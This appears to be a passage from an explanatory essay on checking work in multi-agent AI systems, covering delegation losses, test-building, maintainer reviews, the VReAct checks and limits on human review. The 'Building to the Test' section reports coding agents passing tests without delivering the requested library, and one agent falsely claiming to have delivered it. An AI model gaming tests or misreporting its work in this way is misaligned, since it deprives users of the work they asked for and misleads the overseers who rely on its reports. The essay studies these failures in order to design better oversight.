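| GPT-5 | 91% | 63% | 93% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 28% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen | 82% | No figure | 69% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

Orchestrators also added authors' names. Most were right for older books, but all were wrong for recent ones. A model can describe a book helpfully if it knows it, but otherwise it seems to describe the most similar thing it does know.

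Single agents made such mistakes too, as Claude's 0% shows. But a single agent that searches for a song and finds a novel can see both its own guess and the evidence against it. A subagent told to find a song doesn't know that "song" was the orchestrator's guess. For *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, GPT-5 asked a subagent for the most notable film or short film with that title. The novel appeared in the subagent's search results three times, but the subagent still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that as its answer.

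GPT-5 still got 60% of recent books right under forced delegation, so either many briefs contained no wrong details or subagents often recovered from them. Forbidding orchestrators from adding details would also rule out helpful ones. One orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped its subagent find the right book among others with similar titles.

### Failures that the orchestrator did not see

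Subagents in the experiment returned only their final answers, so the orchestrator could not see what had gone wrong. In one case it told a subagent to take growth rates from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, but the subagent did not report this, and the orchestrator sent more requests, which were also blocked.

Websites blocked 13% of single agents' page visits and 17% to 20% of subagents'. Single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. This doesn't prove that poor communication caused the difference, because the affected questions may not have been equally hard in each setup.

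The researchers then instructed subagents to report every page they could not open. On recent growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy rose by eight or nine points, and gpt-oss-120b's fell by about as much. The set had only 30 requests, so the margins of error were about as large as these changes, and both may be due to chance. GPT-5 still scored far lower than it had as a single agent.

An orchestrator that can't see a subagent's work can still question its answer, but the orchestrators seldom did. On questions about recent facts, they expressed doubt about 3.2% of subagents' answers and delegated the same question again after 8.6%. About a third of the final answers were wrong. The orchestrators' doubts were sometimes misplaced, as when gpt-oss-120b rejected the correct year for *A Gathering of Shadows* because it remembered a different one. Still, going by these figures, too little doubt was the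 more common problem.

### A component library that nothing used

In the book experiment the mistake arose in the brief, but an agent can also have the user's full request and satisfy the tests instead. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents for a component library, a set of reusable parts that programmers can put into their own applications. The parts made up a data table for web pages, with rows that people can sort and select. Microsoft had already built this table in React, a toolkit for web interfaces, and the agents had to reproduce it in Angular, a different toolkit. The written task asked for standalone building blocks and ruled out a single large demonstration page.

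The researchers had 222 tests that operated a web page in a browser and checked, for example, that clicking a column heading sorted the rows. A library displays nothing until an application uses it, so these tests need a demo, a small application that puts the library's parts on a page. The demo is supposed to call the library to sort the rows, but if it sorts them with its own code, the test still passes.

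Both agents were versions of GitHub Copilot, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in all. When the tests were available, an agent could run them and see their names and results, but not their code.

| Condition | Scores out of 222 | Runs with an audited part unused or missing |
|---|---|---|
| No tests available | 148 to 189 | 0 of 6 |
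| Tests available, with advice to treat them as an aid and not the goal | 161, 221, and 222 four times | 2 of 6 |
| Tests available, without that advice | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

With the tests available, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of the 12 the agent had not delivered the library it was asked for. The researchers found this by reading the code for four parts of the table (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) and checking whether the demo called the library for each part or implemented it separately. In 12 cases across the 12 runs, the library contained the part but the demo never used it, and in eight the library lacked the part.

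The researchers confirmed that the 12 parts were unused by replacing the library's code for each part with code that did nothing and rerunning its tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing passed both before and after the change, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing to the score. When the researchers did the same to a Claude run whose demo did call the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. Test results stayed the same for all 12 unused parts, while each of three working parts chosen for comparison produced failures.

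The agents' own reports did not reveal the problem either. One GPT-5.5 agent claimed to have delivered standalone parts for sorting, selection and resizing, but its code was a single 1,758-line file with no library.

The six runs without tests produced real libraries, but with between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours missing. The zero in their row of the table partly follows from the setup, since those agents wrote no demos and had nowhere else to put the code. To score them, the researchers wrote small applications that used each library as an outside programmer would. These applications would have been a good check for all 18 runs, because an application that imports a missing library fails immediately.

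One agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a proper library and scored 161, about the same as the runs without tests. This fits the researchers' explanation that agents go wrong when they start working towards the tests, but it is only one run. The study covers one task and two products, with three attempts per combination, and the researchers leave open how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

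### Maintainers' judgements of working code

Researchers can also ask the people who would use or maintain an agent's work to judge it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tried this twice with open-source software. Its *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks from two large projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts against the projects' standards and found none that a project maintainer could have accepted without changes.

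Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests, so this is weak evidence about code that passes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR's staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix them, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers took on average to do the tasks. The agents had saved some work, but less than a reader might expect from code that passed its tests.

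In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Five models had written 296 of the changes, and 265 of those had passed the benchmark's tests. People had written the other 47, which the projects had accepted, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them.

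METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. This is fair if maintainers would reject sound model work as often as they reject sound human work. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had not fixed the reported problem, some broke other code, and some were too badly written to accept.

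The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a change after a maintainer objects. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a change for only one of those problems. This is compatible with the many faulty tests OpenAI found when it audited the same benchmark, because a model's change can be wrong even when the test that rejects it is faulty.

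Maintainers can write down their standards so that others can apply them later. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which more than 20 maintainers helped turn their standards into criteria for 150 coding tasks. Some criteria are "blockers", which any acceptable solution must meet. Cognition reports 40 hours of work per task and a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark. The company sells a coding agent and ran the comparison itself. Checking code against the written criteria is verification again, and it will miss whatever the maintainers forgot to include.

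### Authors' judgements of research

Maintainers judge small changes to code, but a user may also delegate a whole research project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using papers that two teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work and $3,000 to spend on the model. Each team then graded the agent's paper on its question as they would a conference submission. The teams had spent months on the same questions, so they were about as close as anyone could be to the people the work should serve.

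The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both were rejected. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, so checking whether the code ran would have found little wrong. But they had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as substantive findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the money unspent.

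Both papers also broke the conference's technical rules, partly because the agents ignored strict length limits. A program that counts pages would have caught the length violations.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors who read them knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but consider the papers unambiguously poor, and outside experts can judge one of them. The researchers found much the same problems when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software.

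### What the request leaves out

A person's request is already a step away from the need, as the chain from need to output showed. For example, the researchers counted "novel" as a word that orchestrators had added to the question about *The Night We Met*, so the request evidently listed titles without saying that they were books. GPT-5 guessed wrongly, but it was filling in a detail that the request had left out.

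People leave things out because they expect the reader to know them or to ask. In July 2026, OpenAI gave this as a reason why coding benchmarks contain faulty tasks. Problem descriptions in open-source projects come from often long conversations between maintainers and contributors. A description taken out of its conversation may not match the code the project finally accepted or its accompanying tests.

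A clear request can leave requirements unstated. One of METR's tasks called for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji, gave the function's name and inputs, and pointed to related code. METR's staff considered such requests clear enough to work from. The request did not mention documentation, but the project's maintainers would expect it, and a regular contributor would know that.

A request can also be exact and still miss the need. Suppose the nurses' station will move to another floor next month, so the hospital manager asks whether nurses at the station can hear the pump alarms. An orchestrator that reports correctly on the present station has answered her question, but she will plan the move using the wrong information, and only someone who knows why she asked could notice the mistake.

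The request is still a better reference than the brief, because it comes from the person with the need and the orchestrator has not altered it. It is also already in writing, so comparing a result with it takes little work. But like validation as ISO 9000 defines it, this check is limited by what the customer thought to state.

### Can a model stand in for the user?

Users can't inspect every result that passes between agents, so developers are tempted to give some of the user's role to a model. The least risky way to do this is to have the model ask questions and let the user decide. A user could have answered "Do you mean the book or the song?" in a few seconds, but the orchestrators that Stojanovska and colleagues tested had no way to ask. METR's agents couldn't ask questions either, and some of the work that maintainers rejected might have been acceptable after one round of comments.

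A model has to recognise that it is unsure before it will ask the user, and the results for optional delegation are discouraging. Orchestrators told to answer only what they knew and delegate the rest answered 21% of items from memory, and on average did slightly worse than orchestrators that had to delegate everything. For instance, gpt-oss-120b gave 2021 as the year of *The Room on Rue Amélie*, a book from 2018, without consulting a subagent that could have looked it up.

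Developers can instead tell a model to play the user and let it answer the orchestrator's questions or try out the result. The orchestrators were already doing something similar when they filled in what the user must have meant. GPT-5 guessed the type of book correctly 93% of the time for older books and 6% for recent ones. Guessing a book's type is much simpler than guessing what a hospital wants, so these percentages won't carry over, but the pattern probably will. A simulated user can supply common knowledge about people's needs, but a model playing a hospital manager has no way to tell the orchestrator that the nurses are about to move.

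Many checks require only common knowledge. A simulated programmer who tried to use the Angular library would have found it missing without knowing anything about the customer. Simulated users therefore seem well suited to finding faults that would bother anyone, but not to deciding whether a result is what this user wanted.

A model can also judge finished work against the request. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of revisions. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. This is the best evidence here in favour of model judges. But the reviewers saw no good papers, so a judge that rejects everything would also have been right both times. Testing whether they can recognise acceptable work would require showing them the original authors' papers as well.

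High agreement with people can mislead in a similar way. Stojanovska and colleagues used a model to decide whether two web searches were the same, and it matched the majority of three human annotators on 97% of 102 pairs. But the annotators labelled nearly all the pairs as different, so a judge that always answered "different" would have scored almost as well. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa between the human annotators ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, so the model did about as well as the least consistent pair. That question was narrow and had a written definition. On the looser question of which of two web pages is better, the Qwen team's judges agreed with people less than half the time.

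Human judges are unreliable too, so it would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. METR's maintainers would have rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A model may soon predict what an average reviewer would say as well as another human reviewer could, and perhaps already does.

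But a user who rejects a result is giving their own opinion, not predicting someone else's. The manager can be mistaken about acoustics, but if she says the report doesn't help her plan the move, it has failed to meet her need. Stakeholders can disagree about whether a result meets their needs. A model might fairly summarise their disagreement, but it can't settle whose need comes first.

A judge's correct objections help only if the agent acts on them. When AI reviewers criticised their research design, Kirgis and colleagues' agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings and continued with the same approach.

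## Arranging the checks across layers of agents

A subagent can brief subagents of its own, so a request may pass through several agents before one of them does the work. Each agent rewrites the task and can lose part of it. The system's designer has to decide where to put the checks, who carries them out and what each one compares the work with.

### What four handoffs do to a request

Suppose that the hospital manager's question about the pump alarms goes to an orchestrator, and the task then passes down through four briefs. The agent that receives the fourth brief does the work. Each handoff preserves the task with probability 0.95, meaning that an agent that meets the new brief would still be serving the manager. The last agent meets its brief with probability 0.90. (These are illustrative figures, because measured losses from delegation vary too much between models and tasks to supply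 a typical one.) The result meets the request only if all four handoffs and the work itself succeed:

0.95⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 0.815 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

If developers add tests until the last agent meets its brief 99% of the time, the result meets the request about 81% of the time. Even perfect work by the last agent would raise that only to 81.5%, because the tests compare the work with the fourth brief and cannot recover anything lost in the handoffs. If the developers had instead left the last agent alone and improved each handoff from 95% to 99%, the total would have been about 86%.

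A final check against the manager's own words can catch losses from any stage. With the better tests in place, about 19% of results fail to meet the request. If the final check catches 80% of those, about 4% of all results are wrong and undetected.

Agents running on the same model probably fail on the same requests, which makes the chain more reliable than multiplying the probabilities suggests. Multiplying assumes that each handoff is as likely to succeed on a confusing request as on a clear one. In the extreme case, one request in twenty fails at all four handoffs and the rest fail at none, so the task succeeds 95% of the time instead of 81.5%.

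They also make the checks less reliable. Suppose that half of the failures come from a misreading that the checker tends to share, and that it catches only 20% of those but still 80% of the others. It then catches half of all failures, and nearly 10% of results are wrong and undetected. Adding a second checker that also catches 80% would cut the original 4% to under 1% if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but would leave it at 4% if it missed exactly the same failures.

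### A check for each level of the task

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes checking an agent's work at several levels, as in the V-model. It starts from ReAct, a common design in which a language model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action such as a search, and reading the result. In ReAct, the same model plans the work and decides whether the result is good enough, and nothing outside it can reject its output. An agent that can't make progress therefore keeps acting until it runs out of budget instead of reporting failure.

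In VReAct, each level of the task has its own check:

| Level | What the agent works from | What the matching check examines |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The request, with a statement of what would satisfy it, such as the type of answer | Acceptance check: the final answer |
| Decomposition | The subtasks, their order and what each passes to the next | Integration check: the intermediate results taken together |
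| Step | One tool, one input and the expected type of result | Unit check: a single result |

A check has up to two stages. A "gate" is ordinary code that makes no model calls, such as a rule that the answer must be a person's name. A "judge" is a model that answers one question code can't, and it receives only work that has passed the gate. A controller, also ordinary code, enforces the verdicts, so the agent can't overrule them. After a fixed number of rejections, the agent stops and reports which level failed and on what evidence.

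When a check rejects work, the work goes back to the level that the check compared it with. In one of Afoud and Wu's examples, an agent has to fix software that drops the time zone from timestamps. It edits both the code that writes the timestamps and the code that reads them. Each edit passes its own tests, but together they break three older tests. Since each edit is right on its own, the work goes back to the decomposition, where the agent revises the interface between the two pieces of code. It then redoes only the edits that depend on the change.

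The agent writes the decomposition and the steps, so the integration and unit checks verify the work against the agent's own specification. Only the acceptance check compares the work with the request.

### A chain that fails although its steps pass

Afoud and Wu illustrate the integration check with a question that takes several searches to answer. Ignacio Esparza was born on a continent whose east coast an Italian navigator explored for England, and the agent has to name that navigator's son. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. One version of their agent planned four subtasks:

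| Subtask | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the region where Ignacio Esparza was born | Guadalajara, Jalisco, Mexico (correct) |
| Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region | Giovanni Battista Caviglia (wrong) |
| Find the explorer of the east coast of "the region" in the previous result | James Cook (wrong) |
| Find the navigator with that name | No answer before the budget ran out |

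The first three results passed their unit checks because none was empty, each was the expected type of thing, and each appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved. The acceptance check never ran because there was no final answer to examine.

The fault is in the plan, because the third subtask needs a region but the second returns a person. An integration gate that compared the two types could have rejected the chain at the third subtask without calling a model. If the second subtask had returned the wrong region, the types would have matched and the gate would have passed it. Afoud and Wu would leave that case to the judge.

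### The 47 runs

Afoud and Wu have built the acceptance and unit checks but not the integration check. They tested five versions of the agent on five questions of this kind, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model.

| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Cut off by the provider's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gates, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
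| Gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, judges and a planner | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The eight correct answers are less evidence than they seem. The version with gates and no planner ran on each question twice, and the second pass reproduced the first exactly, so it answered four questions out of five. (Afoud and Wu report identical passes for the version with gates and a planner too, but two identical passes can't produce one correct answer, so one of those statements must be wrong.)

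The gates may not be responsible for the improvement. The versions with gates also had rules that controlled the agent's loop, one of which blocked the agent from repeating an identical action. The plain agents failed by repeatedly calling the same tool, and that rule alone might have prevented those failures. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this possibility and plan to test the rules and the gates separately. They also draw no statistical conclusions, and they note that one of them built all five versions and that the scoring was not blind.

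No version gave a wrong final answer, so the pilot could not test whether the checks catch wrong answers, which is what an orchestrator most needs them to do. In informal trials with larger models, the unchecked agents gave fluent wrong answers, and the judge rejected some wrong answers that had passed every gate.

Once the agent had gates, adding planning made it worse. Afoud and Wu attribute this to the plan lacking its matching check, but they also point out that four subtasks sharing twelve steps get only three each, barely enough to search, read and answer. The pilot can't separate these two explanations.

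Eight of the nine corrections that checks produced came from gates. The ninth came from a judge, which flagged that the agent had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Three lines of code could have caught that. Afoud and Wu suggest running a judge during development and turning each mistake it keeps finding into a gate. The advice is sensible even if the pilot proves little, because gates take almost no resources to run.

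### Independent checkers

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before they used language models. Their usual remedy is independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which another organisation does the checking. *Definition of IV&V*, from the Malaysian government agency JDN, requires that organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer.

A technically independent checker of the infusion pump would work out the problem for herself, with her own sound meter and her own visit to the ward. Managerial independence would let her choose what to examine and report to someone other than the project's manager. Financial independence would prevent the project from stopping her by cutting her budget. Perkin-Elmer's work on Hubble's mirror lacked at least technical and managerial independence, because the staff relied on one device and raised no formal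 concerns outside their division.

The current edition of IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2025) varies its requirements for verification and validation with the system's integrity level, a rating of how much depends on the system. Similarly, NASA's *SWE-141* requires independent checks only for the agency's top category of projects, for second-category projects with payloads in risk class A or B, and for any other project that the head of a mission directorate selects.

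NASA's experience supports the expense. The agency reports that on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, issues came to light well into operations despite the work of its best engineers, and that new tools and perspectives kept revealing more. The National Academies warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent checks just when they should increase them. NASA requires its chief of safety and mission assurance to weigh any reduction, partly because, according to its handbook, projects may underestimate their own risks.

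An independent checker who receives only the specification can verify a system but not validate it. Guidance from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center avoids this limitation by having independent checkers establish both that software follows its original specifications and that it works in the mission environment.

A model that judges a subagent's work can be independent in similar ways. The controller in VReAct gives it something like managerial independence, because the worker can't ignore the verdict. Technical independence is harder to achieve. In the pilot, the judge was the same model as the worker, with the same settings and search results. Afoud and Wu argue that such a judge shares the worker's blind spots and is least reliable exactly where the worker is. Its agreement therefore adds no information, and it may object without good reason. The pilot's judge rejected all five plans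 it saw, typically because a plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same, though no plan can guarantee what a search will find.

Three rejected answers and five rejected plans are too few to establish how such judges behave. But the argument is consistent with the 71 runs in which Hamdi and colleagues' agents made the same mistake in a program and in its expected results. A different and stronger model isn't always necessary, though. Zhang and colleagues tested cheaper models as critics, and these still improved the agents' work after starting fresh with the task and running their own checks. A judge with its own evidence may be more useful than a stronger one that reads only what the worker read.

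Afoud and Wu propose two other remedies. One is to use a stronger model to judge a weaker worker, which should be affordable because a judge makes one or two calls per subtask and the worker makes seven to thirteen. The other is to ask the judge only questions that the gates can supply evidence for, such as whether a given passage supports the answer. That judge would still miss any failure that the gates gave no reason to suspect.

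### What to pass down

An orchestrator can give a subagent only a brief, the orchestrator's full context, or a selection from it. Keeping the contexts separate is much of the reason for delegating, since each subagent reads its own search results and returns only the answer, which keeps the orchestrator's context short. However, a subagent given only a brief can't check it against the original request.

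*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the three options on 50 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants. The system answered 86% correctly when subagents received only an instruction, 84% when they received the orchestrator's full context, and 96% when they received a selection of it. But the paper's results by difficulty level add up to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. An advantage of four questions out of 50 could easily be due to chance.

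The selection also has a weakness that the experiment didn't examine. The orchestrator chooses what to pass on, so it will leave out its information about the doors if it doesn't recognise that doors muffle an alarm.

One compromise is to attach the user's request, word for word, to every brief and withhold the rest of the context. This adds little text because requests are usually short. With the request, the subagent that looked up the song *The Night We Met* would have seen that the other titles in the list were books. However, a subagent might try to answer the whole request or override a deliberate limit in its brief. In Ruan and colleagues' experiment, the full context, which presumably included the request, did no better than an instruction alone, so attaching the request may help only when little else comes with it. A checker needs the request whatever the workers receive, because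 without it the checker cannot detect what a handoff lost.

Developers can also remove handoffs. Cutting the illustrative chain from four handoffs to two raises its limit from 81.5% to about 90%. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared 166 office tasks and judged that 77 needed no delegation. Delegating generally raised costs. Most of the six open models tested got better results with less work when they delegated, but the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse.

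### What to ask for in return

If a subagent returned the full record of its work, the orchestrator could see what went wrong, but Stojanovska and colleagues point out that this would also undo the saving in context. A return contract, a fixed list of things that every subagent must report, is a compromise. In AOrchestra, subagents typically return a short summary, any files or references they produced, and error messages if something failed.

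For the pump alarms, a fuller contract might produce this:

| Item | Subagent's report | What the orchestrator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 48 decibels at ten metres | Use it in the next step |
| Evidence | The function, as a file | Run it |
| Checks | Tested at one metre and ten metres | Choose other distances to test |
| Assumptions | Open air, with nothing between the pump and the listener | Compare them with the ward |
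| Failures | Found no alarm rating for two of the pumps | Look elsewhere or tell the manager |

The line for assumptions helps most to close the gap between the brief and the request. It corresponds to K in Zave and Jackson's argument, so it is never complete, but it gives the orchestrator a chance to notice the doors.

Contracts solve only part of the problem. Stojanovska and colleagues got mixed results from telling subagents to report the pages they couldn't open. A subagent can also fill in a form falsely, like the coding agent that claimed to have delivered a library that didn't exist. An orchestrator can catch this only by using what it receives, for example by running the file, and everything it reads or runs takes up some of the context it saved by delegating.

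### Checking everything or a sample

The table below shows several ways to arrange checks in the chain with four handoffs. The last agent now meets its brief 99% of the time, and each check catches 80% of failures and never rejects good work.

| Arrangement | Meets the request | Wrong and undetected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check against the request | 80.6% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Final check on one result in four | 80.6% | 15.5% | 3.9% |
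| Final check on every result | 80.6% | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| The same, with one fresh attempt after a rejection | 93.1% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| A check on every brief, with every loss it finds put right | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0% |
| A check on every brief and on every result | 95.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

A fresh attempt adds little work on average, since it's needed only 15.5% of the time. But the 93.1% figure assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, and the same model may misread the same request in the same way. Checking the briefs avoids this problem by finding the loss where it occurs.

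The number of briefs to check depends on how the agents are arranged. A single chain of four layers has four briefs. If every orchestrator has three subagents, four layers contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81, or 120, briefs, but there is still only one final result. Checks also raise false alarms. The tool that Amster and colleagues built to compare specifications with requests rejected about 8% of good specifications, and a final check with that rate would wrongly reject nearly 7% of all results.

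Sampling is a poor way to catch failures but a better way to measure them. In the table, checking one result in four leaves four-fifths of the failures undetected. But if developers check 100 results and find 19 failures, they know roughly how often the system goes wrong, and they can find out which kinds of brief cause the failures. Gates need few enough resources to run on every result, so sampling makes sense mainly for checks by judges and people.

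Checkers can also focus on the riskiest work, as NASA's independent checkers do when they rank a system's functions by risk. An orchestrator's doubts might help it choose what to check. Stojanovska and colleagues found that, on recent facts, orchestrators expressed doubt about 3.2% of all answers but only 0.2% of correct ones, so an answer they doubted was usually wrong. Repeating a question was a much worse signal, because orchestrators asked again after 8.8% of correct answers, about as often as after answers in general.

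### How much people can review

People are often the final check, and their time is limited. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged each month. A colleague normally reviews each pull request before it takes effect.

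The company reached the target after ten months. AI tools had by then written about 90% of pull requests, and the company had this much more to review:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with a review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a person's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

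The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

People reviewed more in total, but the amount of code grew much faster. The number of pull requests with written comments from a person rose by about two-thirds, if the shares and totals start from the same months.

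Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss unreported defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The changes the company labels as AI-written may also tend to be safer ones. The study covered a single company that was keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

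Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. In a survey with 239 valid responses, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, based on their own impressions. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat its work.

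Some developers now use AI to decide where to focus in code review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% reported using it to prioritize changes and 13% to prioritize whole pull requests. This saves time, but if the model misses a problem, its rankings may draw the reviewer's attention elsewhere.

### When to ask the user

A user also has limited time, so an orchestrator can't ask about everything. In VReAct, when a level has used up its allowance of rejections, the agent declines and names the level. An orchestrator could then use the report of what failed to ask the user something specific. By then, however, it has already done the work, and it will never ask about a misreading that passes its checks.

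An earlier question costs less. Let p be the chance that the orchestrator's guess is wrong, L the time that a wrong guess would cost the user, and c the time it takes her to answer. Asking is worthwhile if

p × L > c

If a useless report would waste three hours of the manager's time and answering a question takes her one minute, the orchestrator should ask whenever its guess has more than a 1 in 180, or about 0.6%, chance of being wrong. This threshold would justify many questions, and a manager who receives forty will soon answer without reading them, much as the reviewers at He and colleagues' company approved changes without comment. So c has to include the attention that each question takes away from the next.

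The orchestrator also has to estimate p, and a model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right. It therefore helps to ask a question before the first handoff and before any irreversible action, such as ordering new pumps, even when the orchestrator's confidence is high. The first handoff matters because a misreading of the request would carry into every later brief. At the end, the orchestrator can put its main assumptions at the top of its report. A line saying that the figures ignore doors takes the manager a few seconds to read, and she knows whether the ward has any.

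None of these questions would reveal that the nurses' station is about to move, because the orchestrator has no reason to think of it. To find out, the orchestrator would have to ask the manager what she wants the answer for.
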